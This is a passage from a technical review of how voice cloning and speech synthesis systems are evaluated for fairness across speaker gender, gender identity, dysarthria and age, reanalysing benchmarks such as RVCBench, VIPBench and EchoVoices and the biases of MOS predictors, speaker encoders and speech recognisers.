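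Torcoli and colleagues tested enhancement software, so the size of the effect may differ for synthetic voices. If the pattern carries over, a panel of older people could miss a quality gap between two groups of voices that younger people hear clearly. Only 13 of the 304 people who rated the BVCC dataset were 60 or older. BVCC was the main training data for *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (2022), a competition between MOS predictors, so those predictors learned almost entirely from younger people's ratings. Some online listening tests also exclude people whose ratings span a narrow range, assuming they are unreliable. Torcoli and colleagues warn that this could remove older people who are reporting what they hear.

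### Speaker similarity scores

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested whether speaker embeddings match human judgements of identity. They chose 100 American public figures, half of them women, balanced across five accent and ethnic groups and two age ranges (under 45, and 55 or older). Their 1,290 listeners heard pairs of recordings and decided whether both came from the same person. The 9,800 pairs included real recordings, clones made with the commercial system Cartesia Sonic 3, and 8,100 blends of two cloned voices.

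When a pair consisted of someone's real voice and its clone, listeners heard two different speakers 41 percent of the time. With two real recordings of one person, they made the same mistake 31 percent of the time, so cloning accounts for only about 10 percentage points of the 41 percent.

Tang and Groh then computed similarity scores with 11 models and correlated them with the share of listeners who answered "same". The correlations were 0.60 to 0.66 for six models trained to tell speakers apart, 0.46 to 0.51 for four general speech models, and 0.23 for the encoder of Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech. The best model explained 61 percent of the variation that any model could explain, given how much listeners disagreed with one another.

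For ten of the models, the correlations for female and male speakers differed by at most 0.014. Whisper was the exception, with a correlation 0.12 lower for women. Its similarity scores were poor for everyone, and the result doesn't show that it transcribes women less accurately.

Equal correlations are encouraging, but a given score may still mean different things for women and men. Suppose an encoder adds 0.05 to every score for a female voice. The correlation among women would stay the same, but women's clones would score higher than men's clones that listeners judged equally similar to the originals. To detect such an offset, researchers would have to compare the scores of female and male pairs that listeners judged equally similar. Tang and Groh have released the judgements, speaker genders and embeddings needed for this comparison. Measures of speaker diversity also use embeddings and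 need their own calibration.

Voice cloning tests mostly compare a clone with its original speaker, but only 400 VIPBench pairs do this. On those pairs, the six speaker models had correlations of 0.34 to 0.51. Tang and Groh do not break these down by gender, and they report no results by speaker age. They also left out speaker-recognition models built on general speech models, which many cloning papers use. Whatever the speaker's group, a high similarity score is weaker evidence that listeners will hear the same person when the pair includes a clone, because listeners accepted high-scoring synthetic pairs less often than the results for real recordings would predict.

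### Errors that come from the speech recogniser

The recogniser's own mistakes count towards the word error rate (WER). If they simply add to those in the synthetic speech, a comparison between groups gives

measured gap = gap in the speech + gap in the recogniser

One test with one recogniser cannot separate these terms. For example, in *Idiolect*, a paper about a tool for writing software by voice, Considine, Albion and Si (2023) had eight macOS voices speak 100 commands and transcribed the audio with three versions of the Vosk recogniser. They found a substantially lower WER for the female voices and called the cause unclear.

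With the largest recogniser, the average error rate was 49 percent for the four female voices and 77 percent for the four male voices. Much of that gap came from three voices. The male voices Fred and Rocko had error rates of 89 and 98 percent, while the female voice Samantha had 29 percent. Without these three, the gap shrinks from 28 points to about 5. Fred and Rocko may be hard for anyone to understand, or Vosk may handle them unusually badly. Human transcribers could have helped to distinguish these explanations. The three recognisers belong to the same family and may share the same weaknesses, so agreement among them doesn't settle the question.

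Research on human speech gives no reliable correction for gender. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which recognisers did worse for women, others in which they did better, and others in which the direction depended on the subgroup. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), men had a higher WER than women with every recogniser, though the difference was significant in only some analyses. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which covers systems that transcribe individual speech sounds, reports similar error rates for men and women in three datasets.

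*Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T in 19 languages. The gender with fewer errors varied by language and dataset, and differences in pitch, loudness and speaking rate rarely corresponded to the gaps in error rates. The data also included a few recordings from people who identified as neither male nor female. Whisper's error rate for these speakers was 37 percent higher than for men in German, but no different in English. These results are only exploratory because there were between 8 and 86 such recordings per language. Francis and colleagues found that different scores of the same voice clones can conflict for gender-expansive speakers.

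Some of the disagreement comes from the composition of the test sets. In Fair-Speech, a dataset built for fairness research, men had about twice the WER of women. Herron and colleagues note that the men were also far more likely to be African American, a group whose speech recognisers often transcribe less accurately. They recommend averaging the results for each speaker before averaging over a group. By their calculation, detecting a gap of 10 percentage points requires about 35 speakers per group if speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap of 2 points would require nearly 900 speakers per group.

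The choice of recogniser can reverse how older adults rank against other age groups. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares recognisers on Fair-Speech by age. Speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper models (11.8 percent for the medium-sized model) and the lowest with Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2.8 percent for the larger model). A researcher who scored synthetic voices of that age with Whisper could therefore find a higher error rate than for other ages, which would not appear with Qwen3.

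Children are the clearest case, because Herron and colleagues found that studies agree that speech recognition is worse for them. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) reports that Whisper's medium model had a WER of 119 percent on Arabic-speaking children, but 60 and 20 percent on two mainly adult datasets. (A WER can exceed 100 percent when the recogniser inserts many extra words.) *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports that Whisper made markedly more errors on children than on adults in two collections of recordings that include both.

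However, the gap between error rates for children and adults varies too much for a fixed correction. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, cites one set of recordings with a WER of 12 percent for adults and 18 percent for children aged 3 to 5, and another with 14.7 and 15.0 percent respectively. These figures also don't show how accurately recognisers transcribe synthetic child voices, whose articulation may be closer to an adult's.

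One solution is to ask people to write down what they hear. For *ParsVoice*, two Persian speakers transcribed 90 synthetic clips without seeing the intended text. They agreed on 97.8 percent of the words, and the word error rate (WER) was 4.78 percent. In a separate comparison of training-set sizes, two automatic recognisers disagreed about whether more data helped. When the training data increased from 530 to 2,200 hours, the WER of the synthetic speech fell from 20.1 to 17.8 percent with Google's recogniser but rose from 27.8 to 30.4 percent with a Persian version of Whisper. Human transcribers may also find some voices harder to understand than others, but that difficulty is part of what an intelligibility test should measure.

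### What better evaluation would cost

Yang and colleagues recommend that developers publish results for each group and, where relevant, describe their raters' backgrounds. They want automatic MOS predictions to come with a margin of error and advise against treating small differences as real improvements without one. For speaker similarity, they propose encoders trained on many languages and kinds of speakers instead of mainly on English. They also ask authors to disclose the reference recordings, test material and listening-test procedure so that others can repeat the comparison.

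Large and diverse listener panels take time and money. BVCC required nearly 57,000 ratings and still included only 13 people over 60. Yang and colleagues also say that scores from separate listening tests are not comparable, so each new system needs a test in which the same people rate both old and new speech. Test sets would also have to grow, since some well-known cloning papers used only 40 utterances, too few to split by gender and age. Disclosure costs much less, and group results add little expense if a test set already has enough speakers of known gender and age.

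Some developers object that additional measures would slow their work and make systems harder to compare. Yang and colleagues accept that this may be true at first but expect the field to settle on common methods. They also urge researchers to follow ITU-T P.808, an international standard for online listening tests. This could work against fairer testing because, as Torcoli and colleagues note, the standard requires participants with normal hearing. More than 65 percent of people over 60 have some age-related hearing loss, so a panel that follows the standard excludes most of them.

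## Voice cloning experiments that compare speakers by gender

In most experiments on gender and voice cloning, researchers take reference recordings from two or more groups of speakers, have a cloning system read sentences in each voice, and average the scores by group. The usual scores are speaker similarity, mean opinion score (MOS) and word error rate (WER).

For a fair comparison, the sentences should be equally difficult for every group, and the reference recordings should be similar in length, noise level and recording equipment. Researchers should also score the speakers' real recordings to check for bias in the scoring software. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions.

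### Women and men in RVCBench

RVCBench, which Jin and colleagues designed to test cloning systems under difficult conditions, has the widest comparison. Its appendix gives results by gender for 22 open systems, 18 from the main study and four others. All of them cloned the same 22 women and 18 men from the VCTK corpus, who have 12 English accents between them. In each test, the system received a reference recording and a sentence that the same person had also recorded, so software could compare the clone with the person's own reading of that sentence.

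The appendix reports five scores. The encoder ECAPA-TDNN computes speaker similarity, the automatic predictor UTMOS estimates the MOS, and the speech recogniser Whisper supplies the transcripts for the WER. Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) measures how far the clone's spectrum is from the real recording's. The emotion match is the share of clones for which a classifier assigns the same emotion to the clone and the real recording.

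For each score, the table shows how many systems did better for women and how many did better for men, based on the published figures, which have two decimals. The last column shows how many gaps exceed twice their standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance.

| Score | Better for women | Better for men | Tied | Average gap | Gaps above two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
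| Speaker similarity | 13 | 6 | 3 | 0.005, women better | 1 for women, 1 for men |
| Predicted MOS | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.07, women better | 13 for women, 1 for men |
| WER | 6 | 1 | 15 | 0.9 points, women better | 1 for women |
| MCD | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0.26 dB, men better | 4 for men |
| Emotion match | 1 | 21 | 0 | 10.5 points, men better | 18 for men |

Jin and colleagues calculated the standard errors by resampling whole speakers. The standard error of a gap between women and men is

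SE(gap) = √( SE(women)² + SE(men)² )

For Fish Audio S2, similarity was 0.51 for women and 0.50 for men, each with a standard error of 0.01. The gap of 0.01 is smaller than its standard error of 0.014. The system's MCD was 5.11 for women and 4.62 for men, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.17. That gap of 0.49 is 2.2 times its standard error of 0.22.

Although 20 of the 22 systems agree, they all cloned the same 40 people, so their results are closer to one observation about these speakers than to 22 separate ones. If two or three of the women have voices that are hard to clone, they can lower the women's average in every system. RVCBench also includes 20 women and 20 men from LibriTTS, so researchers could repeat the comparison with different people.

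Jin and colleagues conclude that men have a consistent advantage on MCD, while similarity and WER are fairly stable across genders. The similarity results support this conclusion. StyleTTS2 copied women more closely (0.27 against 0.19) and XTTS copied men more closely (0.47 against 0.44). OpenVoice's gap of 0.07 in favour of men falls just short of two standard errors. In WER, only MGM-Omni has a gap clearly larger than chance (20 percent for women against 28 percent for men). Several other WER gaps are a single percentage point, and their standard errors round to zero, so the published figures are too coarse to show whether these gaps are significant.

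### What the similarity and naturalness scores may hide

Near-equal similarity scores are reassuring only if the encoder is equally accurate for women's and men's voices. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a study of professional voice actors, gives reason to doubt this of ECAPA-TDNN. Among 360 actors of known gender, the encoder misidentified women 23.3 percent of the time and men 6.0 percent. A second encoder, tested on the same people, misidentified women 2.4 percent of the time and men 2.9 percent. According to the study, the size of ECAPA-TDNN's gap also depends on how many candidates of the same gender each voice is compared with.

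If ECAPA-TDNN places different women's voices closer together than different men's, a woman's clone could drift towards another woman's voice and lose little of its score. Researchers could correct for this by measuring how similar the encoder finds two strangers of the same gender:

adjusted similarity = (clone − strangers) / (same person − strangers)

Suppose that two real recordings of the same person have an average similarity score of 0.70 for both genders, but recordings of two different women average 0.20 and recordings of two different men average 0.10. A clone that scores 0.50 has covered 60 percent of the distance between the different-speaker and same-speaker averages for a woman, and 67 percent for a man. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for RVCBench's speakers. Equal scores could therefore hide a disadvantage for women, but this is unproven.

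The higher predicted MOS for women in 20 systems may also come from the scoring software, UTMOS. UTMOS, an entry in the VoiceMOS Challenge 2022, was trained mainly on BVCC, where ratings are about 0.14 points higher for female speakers. A predictor that had learned this preference would give women's clones higher scores even if the systems cloned men and women equally well. The average gap in RVCBench is only half as large as the one in BVCC. The appendix's gender tables don't include scores for real recordings, which would have tested this explanation directly.

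Jin and colleagues also ran a small listening test, in which people rated the clips 4.67 out of 5 on average. They warn that ratings so close to the top cannot confirm fine differences between good systems. A gap of 0.07 between women and men is also too small for such ratings to confirm.

The emotion match has the largest gaps, but it seems to depend more on the speaker than on the system. The one Australian speaker scored at least 0.90 with 21 of the 22 systems, while the speakers with Indian accents averaged between 0.54 and 0.65 with every system. Clips often match by chance when the classifier gives nearly all of a person's recordings the same label. If it labels 90 percent of a man's real and cloned clips "neutral" and the rest "sad", random pairs will match 82 percent of the time. If a woman's labels split 70 to 30, random pairs will match only 58 percent. The men's higher scores may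 therefore reflect more uniform labels rather than better copies of their emotion. A score that corrects for chance matches, such as Cohen's kappa, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether spectral distortion is comparable across pitch ranges

MCD and speaker similarity often give opposite results. In 12 of the 22 systems, women's clones were more similar to the speaker than men's according to ECAPA-TDNN, but further from the real recording according to MCD.

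Pitch is one possible reason. MCD compares the broad shape of two spectra, but a voice contains energy only at multiples of its fundamental frequency. A man's voice at 120 Hz has 33 of these harmonics up to 4,000 Hz, while a woman's voice at 200 Hz has 20, so software has fewer points from which to estimate the shape of the higher voice's spectrum. A clone also rarely follows the melody of the real recording exactly. When the pitch differs, the harmonics fall at different frequencies, and the estimated shape can change even if the vocal tract's shape has not. This error is likely to be larger for higher voices because their harmonics are further apart.

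How much this matters in RVCBench is unknown. A simple test would be to have women and men read the same sentences twice and calculate the MCD between each speaker's two readings. If the women's MCD were also about 0.26 dB higher in this test, cloning would not be the cause of the gap.

However, a fixed bias in the measure would not explain why the gap varied between systems. Men had an advantage of 0.52 dB in CosyVoice 2 and 0.04 dB in OpenVoice, while women had an advantage of 0.14 dB in OZSpeech. Some systems may actually reproduce women's spectra less accurately, but with standard errors of around 0.2 dB, much of the variation could be due to chance.

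Accent may also contribute to the measured gender gap. With Qwen3-TTS, the average MCD ranged from 2.85 for Canadian speakers to 4.24 for Indian speakers, a difference five times as large as the system's gender gap. The gender results do not adjust for accent, so if the women and men differ in their mix of accents, part of the accent gap will appear as a gender gap.

### Gender-expansive speakers

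Francis and colleagues compared voice clones of 14 gender-expansive speakers, who do not identify as cisgender, with clones of 14 speakers from the GLOBE corpus, half labelled male and half female, all with American accents. The gender-expansive speakers came from MAGES, a corpus of speech from the mid-Atlantic United States in which people describe their own gender. The team joined recordings of each person into a reference of about 10 seconds, which six systems then used to synthesize 15 sentences in that person's voice.

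In the listening test, 16 people heard clones of eight of the speakers, four from each corpus. On each screen, they heard a short real recording and one clone from each system, and rated from 0 to 100 how similar each clone was to the real voice. Each person completed three screens per speaker and gave 144 ratings in total.

Three encoders also scored the clones of all 28 speakers for similarity to the original voice. In the table, "higher" means that clones of gender-expansive speakers scored significantly higher than clones of comparison speakers, "lower" means they scored significantly lower, and "same" means no significant difference.

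| System | Listeners' average, gender-expansive | Listeners' average, comparison | Listeners | ECAPA-TDNN | TitaNet-L | ReDimNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 74.7 | 67.8 | Higher | Higher | Same | Higher |
| E2 TTS | 72.1 | 65.2 | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| CosyVoice 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | Higher | Higher | Same | Higher |
| Zonos | 46.8 | 50.1 | Same | Higher | Lower | Same |
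| XTTS | 42.9 | 55.0 | Lower | Same | Same | Higher |
| LinaSpeech | 39.9 | 58.9 | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Listeners found gender-expansive clones more similar with three systems, by about 7 points each, and less similar with two, by 12 and 19 points.

With only four rated speakers per group, these differences are much less certain than the published p-values imply. The effect sizes and t-values fit a test that treats all 192 ratings of each group as independent. But each speaker's clones received 48 ratings, and ratings of the same person's clones tend to be similar. Even a correlation of 0.1 between them would make the standard errors about 2.4 times as large. LinaSpeech's t-value would fall from 6.8 to 2.9, which is still significant with four speakers per group, but XTTS's would fall from 4.1 to 1.7 and F5-TTS's from 3.0 to 1.3, which are not.

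The differences between systems are stronger evidence, because all six systems cloned the same eight people. Gender-expansive clones scored 7 points higher than comparison clones with F5-TTS but 19 points lower with LinaSpeech. A speaker who is hard for every system to clone cannot explain this 26-point difference. Poor overall quality alone doesn't explain LinaSpeech's result either, because it ranked third of the six systems for comparison speakers and last for gender-expansive speakers.

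### Where the automatic scores conflict

Results from the ReDimNet-M encoder matched the listeners' results for five of the six systems, compared with four for ECAPA-TDNN and two for TitaNet-L. None of the three encoders detected the 12-point drop that listeners heard with XTTS, and ReDimNet-M scored the gender-expansive clones higher for that system.

Some of the conflict may arise because the encoders scored 28 speakers and the listeners heard only eight. Encoder scores for those eight alone would allow a fairer comparison. Individual listeners are also an imperfect standard. In VIPBench, an average listener agreed with the majority of the others on 73 percent of voice pairs, while Tang and Groh found that one encoder, Resemblyzer, agreed with the majority of all listeners on 79 percent. The average of 16 listeners should be more reliable than one person's judgement, but it still contains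 noise.

Two automatic MOS predictors also gave conflicting results. UTMOS scored gender-expansive clones 0.04 to 0.10 points lower with all six systems. The other predictor, a fine-tuned wav2vec2, scored them higher with CosyVoice 2 and LinaSpeech and found no significant difference with the other four. Francis and colleagues treat these results as conflicting with the human ratings, but their listeners rated only similarity, so the listening test cannot show which predictor is right.

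The WER results were less mixed. With LinaSpeech, the rate was 14.1 percent for gender-expansive clones and 7.2 percent for comparison clones. Francis and colleagues report this as the only significant difference, but the E2 TTS rates were 4.0 and 2.1 percent, and the t-value they list for that difference (2.17) would also pass the usual 5 percent threshold. E2 TTS clones of gender-expansive speakers may therefore be closer to the original voice but slightly harder for Whisper to transcribe.

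### Two corpora instead of one

Every gender-expansive speaker in the study came from one corpus and every comparison speaker from another. The recordings can differ in microphone, room, background noise and speaking style, all of which affect both the clone and its similarity score. A system that clones noisy recordings poorly could therefore seem biased against whichever group has the noisier recordings. The team converted the audio to the same sampling rate and loudness, but this removes only some of the differences.

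The gender labels in GLOBE are assumed, so the comparison speakers may include gender-expansive people, which would make the groups more alike and the measured gap smaller. Trans women, trans men and non-binary people may also have quite different voices, so an average over four or 14 gender-expansive speakers can hide a system's failure with some of them.

Francis and colleagues suggest that training data explains why XTTS and LinaSpeech did worse with gender-expansive speakers than F5-TTS and E2 TTS. XTTS and LinaSpeech were trained on recordings of people reading aloud, while F5-TTS and E2 TTS were trained on Emilia, whose online video and podcast speech probably includes a wider range of people. The explanation is plausible, but the systems also differ in size and architecture, so testing it properly would require training the same system once on each kind of data.

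Similarity ratings may also miss the loss of vocal features that express a speaker's identity. Francis and colleagues cite earlier work in which queer listeners found that TTS systems made gay men's and other queer voices sound less queer. A clone that kept a person's pitch and timbre could score well despite losing such features. Listeners from the community concerned could judge this better, but the study does not report whether any of its 16 raters were queer or transgender.

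Larger studies need more recordings, but a public corpus that identifies people as transgender could expose them to harassment or make their voices easier to misuse. Francis and colleagues recommend controlled access, anonymisation and a leading role for the communities involved in creating such data.

### Women and men with dysarthria

Anuprabha M and colleagues reported gender results for F5-TTS clones of speakers with dysarthria. Their 11 speakers, drawn from the TORGO corpus, were three women and five men with dysarthria and one woman and two men who were healthy. The table gives the parity difference and disparate impact ratio for each gender, with healthy speakers as the reference group.

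| Measure | Men: difference | Men: ratio | Women: difference | Women: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in WER | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Change in character error rate | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Speaker similarity | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Prosody | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

The men's larger disparity in intelligibility means that their clones lost more of the impairment, not that the clones were harder to understand. Differences in severity probably explain this, since all the speakers with severe dysarthria were men and two of the three women had only mild dysarthria.

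The women had the larger disparity in prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Severity cannot explain this, because prosody scores generally fell as dysarthria became more severe, which would have given the men the larger disparity. F5-TTS may copy women's prosody less faithfully, but with only three women, the result could as easily be due to one of them speaking in an unusual way.

The prosody gap also looks larger when measured by differences than by ratios. The difference for women, 0.36, is more than three times the 0.11 for men, but the ratios of 0.88 and 0.96 mean that women scored about 12 percent below the healthy baseline and men about 4 percent below. The ratios and differences for gender imply a healthy prosody score of around 3, while those for the severity groups imply one below 1, so the two sets of differences are apparently on different scales. The paper does not specify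 whether women and men had separate baselines. If they did, the women's baseline came from a single healthy woman.

Similarity, the measure closest to the purpose of cloning, hardly differed between women and men.

### Breathy and creaky voices

Some gender differences may involve how a person uses their voice. In breathy voice, air escapes through partly open vocal folds, while in creaky voice the folds vibrate slowly and irregularly. Ordinary, clear voice is called modal. *Speak Your Mind* (Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these qualities are preserved by speech continuation systems, which take a few seconds of someone talking and generate more speech, ideally in the same voice.

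The prompts were 299 short texts spoken by synthetic voices from Microsoft's Azure service. The team used voice conversion software to make breathy, creaky and end-creak versions (in end-creak, the creak increases towards the end). It then took three measurements of each prompt and continuation. Two compare the strength of the lowest harmonic with that of higher parts of the spectrum, and tend to be high for breathy voices and low for creaky ones. The third, smoothed cepstral peak prominence (CPPS), is high when the voice is clear and regular.

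Two of the four systems used the same voice for every speaker, female for SpeechGPT and male for the basic version of SpiritLM. The expressive version of SpiritLM tended to use a female-sounding voice and lower its pitch for male prompts, which probably helps explain why its similarity scores were higher for women (0.12) than for men (0.08). Only VAE-GSLM reproduced distinct speakers, with scores of 0.57 for women and 0.50 for men, but it produced speech for only 53 percent of prompts. The analysis covers only the 635 prompts for which all four systems worked.

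The continuations were less breathy and less creaky than the prompts, and Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that this reduction was greater for female prompts. The female prompts were slightly creakier than the male ones, but the female continuations were less creaky than the male ones, especially after breathy and creaky prompts.

The evidence is stronger for creak than for breathiness. By the two harmonic measures, female continuations were breathier than male ones, even after breathy prompts. The only evidence that systems suppress breathiness more in women is therefore CPPS, which was higher for women after breathy and modal prompts.

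For creak, the result depends on the system. After creaky prompts, SpiritLM's output had higher CPPS for women than for men, and the creak in women's voices was strongly reduced. But SpiritLM barely copied the speaker, so the clear voice may be its default. VAE-GSLM's output had higher CPPS for men than for women, as the unmodified prompts did. Its similarity scores still suggest a disadvantage for women with creaky voices, because they fell from 0.57 with unmodified prompts to 0.44 with creaky ones for women, and from 0.50 to 0.46 for men. The scores varied widely from clip to clip, and the team did not test this particular contrast.

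For a woman with a naturally creaky voice, such a change would make the clone sound more conventional than she does. No one has tested whether the current cloning systems in RVCBench do the same. Researchers could find out by grouping real speakers by voice quality and measuring the same three properties in their clones.

### Whether one gender does better

The experiments show no consistent gender difference in how closely clones resemble the original speaker. F5-TTS offers the best comparison because three studies used it. In RVCBench, its similarity scores were slightly higher for men than for women (0.55 against 0.53). Among speakers with dysarthria, the ratio of their scores to those of healthy speakers was also slightly better for men (0.88 against 0.84). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the studies used different encoders. In the third study, listeners judged F5-TTS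 clones of gender-expansive speakers to be somewhat closer to the originals than clones of comparison speakers.

RVCBench is large enough to rule out a big gap in encoder-measured similarity for most of the systems, at least on speakers like those in VCTK, but it could not reliably detect a small one. With a standard error of about 0.014, a study has a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.04. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would take roughly 600 speakers, about 15 times as many. Listeners might not hear a gap that small, so a listening test with more speakers would probably be a better use of effort.

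Three scores favour one gender in nearly every system, but they don't all favour the same one. Predicted naturalness is better for women, while spectral distortion and emotion match are better for men. The measure itself could plausibly explain each of these differences. For gender-expansive speakers, results seem to depend more on the system than on any general tendency, and LinaSpeech is the clearest case of a system that performs worse for them.

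## Experiments on children's and older people's voices

Large datasets of children's speech are scarce, so most systems learn mainly from adult speech. Age could therefore cause bigger cloning failures than gender, but researchers have tested the effects of age much less. The widest comparison by age puts everyone over 30 in one group, and the main experiment on small children and people over 75 includes no younger adults.

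### Why training on adults may not be enough

A small child's vocal tract is so short that its resonances lie outside the adult range. In the tube model, the lowest resonance is at c / 4L, which is about 490 Hz for an 18 cm tract, 580 Hz for 15 cm and 875 Hz for 10 cm. A speaker encoder trained mainly on adults may place a child's voice close to that of a high-voiced woman, making the clone sound like one. High pitch makes this worse, because a voice at 300 Hz has only 13 harmonics below 4,000 Hz for estimating the resonances.

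*You've got a friend in me* (2026), which describes the design of a robot for newly arrived children in Canada, reports that good child-like voices are still hard to find and that models trained mainly on adults often miss the pitch range and timbre that children expect. These claims come from the designers' experience, not from measurements.

Children's timing and articulation also vary. Khan, Wihlborg and colleagues noted in *Controlling formant frequencies with neural text-to-speech* (2023) that children's speech contains hesitations and articulation errors, and that children are hard to record because they have short attention spans and weak reading skills. A faithful clone of a four-year-old's voice might have to reproduce some of those errors, but most users want every word pronounced correctly.

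Older speakers' vocal folds vibrate less evenly, so successive cycles differ in length (jitter) and strength (shimmer), which can make a voice sound hoarse. TTSonic represents speech at 50 points per second, so a voice at 200 Hz completes four cycles between points. Its spectrogram can show differences between single cycles only indirectly, and the vocoder has to recreate them. A vocoder trained on smoother voices may leave some of them out. Tremor is slow enough to appear in the spectrogram, but the system still has to reproduce it from the reference recording.

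A clone can also lose an older person's slower speaking rate. *Cross-Linguistic Persona-Driven Data Synthesis for Robust Multimodal Cognitive Decline Detection* (2026) describes a library of 551 female and 436 male older voices, which the cloning system IndexTTS2 used to speak invented texts. The system took the timbre from the reference recording but the prosody from the text, so the cloned speech may not be slower. The team also ran noise reduction on the recordings, which may have removed some breath noise. They list lower pitch as a typical feature of old voices, although Gisladottir and colleagues found that men's pitch rises after 60.

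### Copying the voice and pronouncing the text

A system can copy a child's voice and still fail to pronounce the words. For example, *A Text-to-Speech Pipeline, Evaluation Methodology, and Initial Fine-Tuning Results for Child Speech* (2022) trained Tacotron 2, an earlier TTS model, on MyST, a corpus of children's speech. After 200,000 steps the model had still not learned which part of the text to speak at each moment. With a cleaned part of the corpus it learned some of this, and the output had a child-like pitch but was completely unintelligible. The study then took a model already trained on an adult's speech and fine-tuned it on one child's, which made the output slightly intelligible, though still robotic.

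Current systems learn pronunciation from far more speech, so they may now fail more often in the opposite way, producing clear words in a voice that sounds too old. People can detect unclear words by transcribing the speech, but to detect a voice that sounds too old, listeners have to compare the clone with the child or guess the speaker's age.

Automatic quality scores may be unreliable for children's speech. *Improved Child Text-to-Speech Synthesis through Fastpitch-based Transfer Learning* (2023) used MOSNet, a model that predicts listeners' mean opinion scores. MOSNet gave real adult speech 3.78 and real child speech 2.91. Synthetic child speech scored 3.10, higher than the real child speech. The paper questions whether MOSNet works for children's speech. The adult recordings also came from a different corpus, so recording quality may have contributed to the gap between real adult and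 child speech.

### Age groups in RVCBench

RVCBench's appendix divides its 40 VCTK speakers into three age groups. This table averages the published scores of all 22 systems except CosyVoice 2 and ZipVoice.

| Score | Under 20 | 20 to 29 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | 0.458 | 0.475 | 0.466 |
| Predicted MOS | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.97 |
| WER | 6.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| MCD | 5.03 dB | 5.27 dB | 5.18 dB |
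| Emotion match | 71% | 78% | 71% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that a speaker's age does not affect cloning, and most of the differences are small. Similarity was lower for speakers under 20 than for those in their twenties in 16 of the 20 systems, but usually by only 0.01 to 0.03. Only XTTS had a gap larger than twice its standard error (0.40 for the under-20s against 0.46 for those in their twenties). MCD scores, however, were better for the under-20s in 18 systems.

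The test could easily have missed a real effect, however, because two of the groups are tiny. The average for all 40 speakers is a weighted average of the three groups, so the published figures indicate the group sizes. Sizes of 4, 34 and 2 fit the MCD results of system after system. For F5-TTS, for example:

(4 × 4.61 + 34 × 4.74 + 2 × 5.19) / 40 = 4.75

This matches the published overall figure. With only two people aged 30 or over, resampling whole speakers can produce just three groups: both people, the first one twice, or the second one twice. If the two score alike, the standard error rounds to zero, even though a third person might score differently. Predicted MOS is lower for this group in 17 systems, but that may reflect only these two voices.

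Even with more speakers, these age bands could not show how well the systems clone a five-year-old or an eighty-year-old.

### Pretraining on speakers of the same age

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to build digital personas that preserve the voices and memories of children and older people. In *EchoVoices*, they tested whether a TTS model copies such speakers better after training on other speakers of a similar age.

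They used two Mandarin datasets. SeniorTalk has 55.5 hours of spontaneous speech from 202 people aged 75 to 85, and ChildMandarin has 41.3 hours from 397 children aged 3 to 5, recorded on smartphones. For each dataset, the team did the following:

1. They pretrained VITS, an open TTS model, on 90 percent of the speakers.
2. They replaced the speaker embeddings it had learned with random numbers, so that it would not cling to the old voices.
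3. They fine-tuned it on the remaining 10 percent, about 20 older people or 40 children.

For comparison, they fine-tuned a model on the same 10 percent without the first step. VITS needs this fine-tuning for every new speaker, so the experiment does not test zero-shot cloning.

A speech recogniser supplied the character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, and three encoders scored speaker similarity.

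| Speakers | Pretraining | CER, real speech | CER, synthetic speech | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | pyannote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 to 85 | No | 42.60% | 50.52% | 0.5608 | 0.9503 | 0.5593 |
| Aged 75 to 85 | Yes | 36.11% | 45.63% | 0.5644 | 0.9512 | 0.5637 |
| Aged 3 to 5 | No | 55.44% | 42.58% | 0.5999 | 0.9566 | 0.5899 |
| Aged 3 to 5 | Yes | 48.93% | 39.18% | 0.6116 | 0.9583 | 0.5972 |

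Xu and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes the synthetic speech much easier to understand, but their CER figures are not good evidence that it helped with pronunciation. With pretraining, the CER of the synthetic speech fell by 4.9 points for older speakers and 3.4 for children. The CER of the real recordings fell more, by 6.5 points in both datasets, even though changing a TTS model cannot change a real recording. Something else must have differed between the two conditions, perhaps the choice of clips or the recogniser, and they do not explain it.

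The error rates are also surprisingly high, given that the team's best recogniser had a CER of 14.8 percent on SeniorTalk and 17.7 percent on ChildMandarin in a separate test. The TTS test must have used a weaker recogniser or harder clips, so its CERs may be a poor measure of how well a person would understand the speech.

Similarity rose slightly with all three encoders in both datasets. The largest gain was 0.012, measured by ECAPA-TDNN on children's voices. The same encoder measured a gain of 0.004 for older speakers. Xu and colleagues give no margins of error and ran no listening test. The three encoders scored the same voices, so their agreement does not rule out chance.

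The synthetic children's voices had a lower CER than the real ones, while the synthetic older people's voices had a higher CER. VITS may have replaced the children's unclear articulation with more standard pronunciation, which would make the speech easier to understand but less faithful to the original voices. Noise in the smartphone recordings could also explain the children's result.

The experiment only weakly supports the idea that a lack of suitable training data causes poor copies. Pretraining added speakers of the right age, but it also increased the total amount of speech, by about 50 hours for the older group and 37 for the children. The same amount of adult speech might have helped just as much. Xu and colleagues also don't say what the comparison model had learned before fine-tuning.

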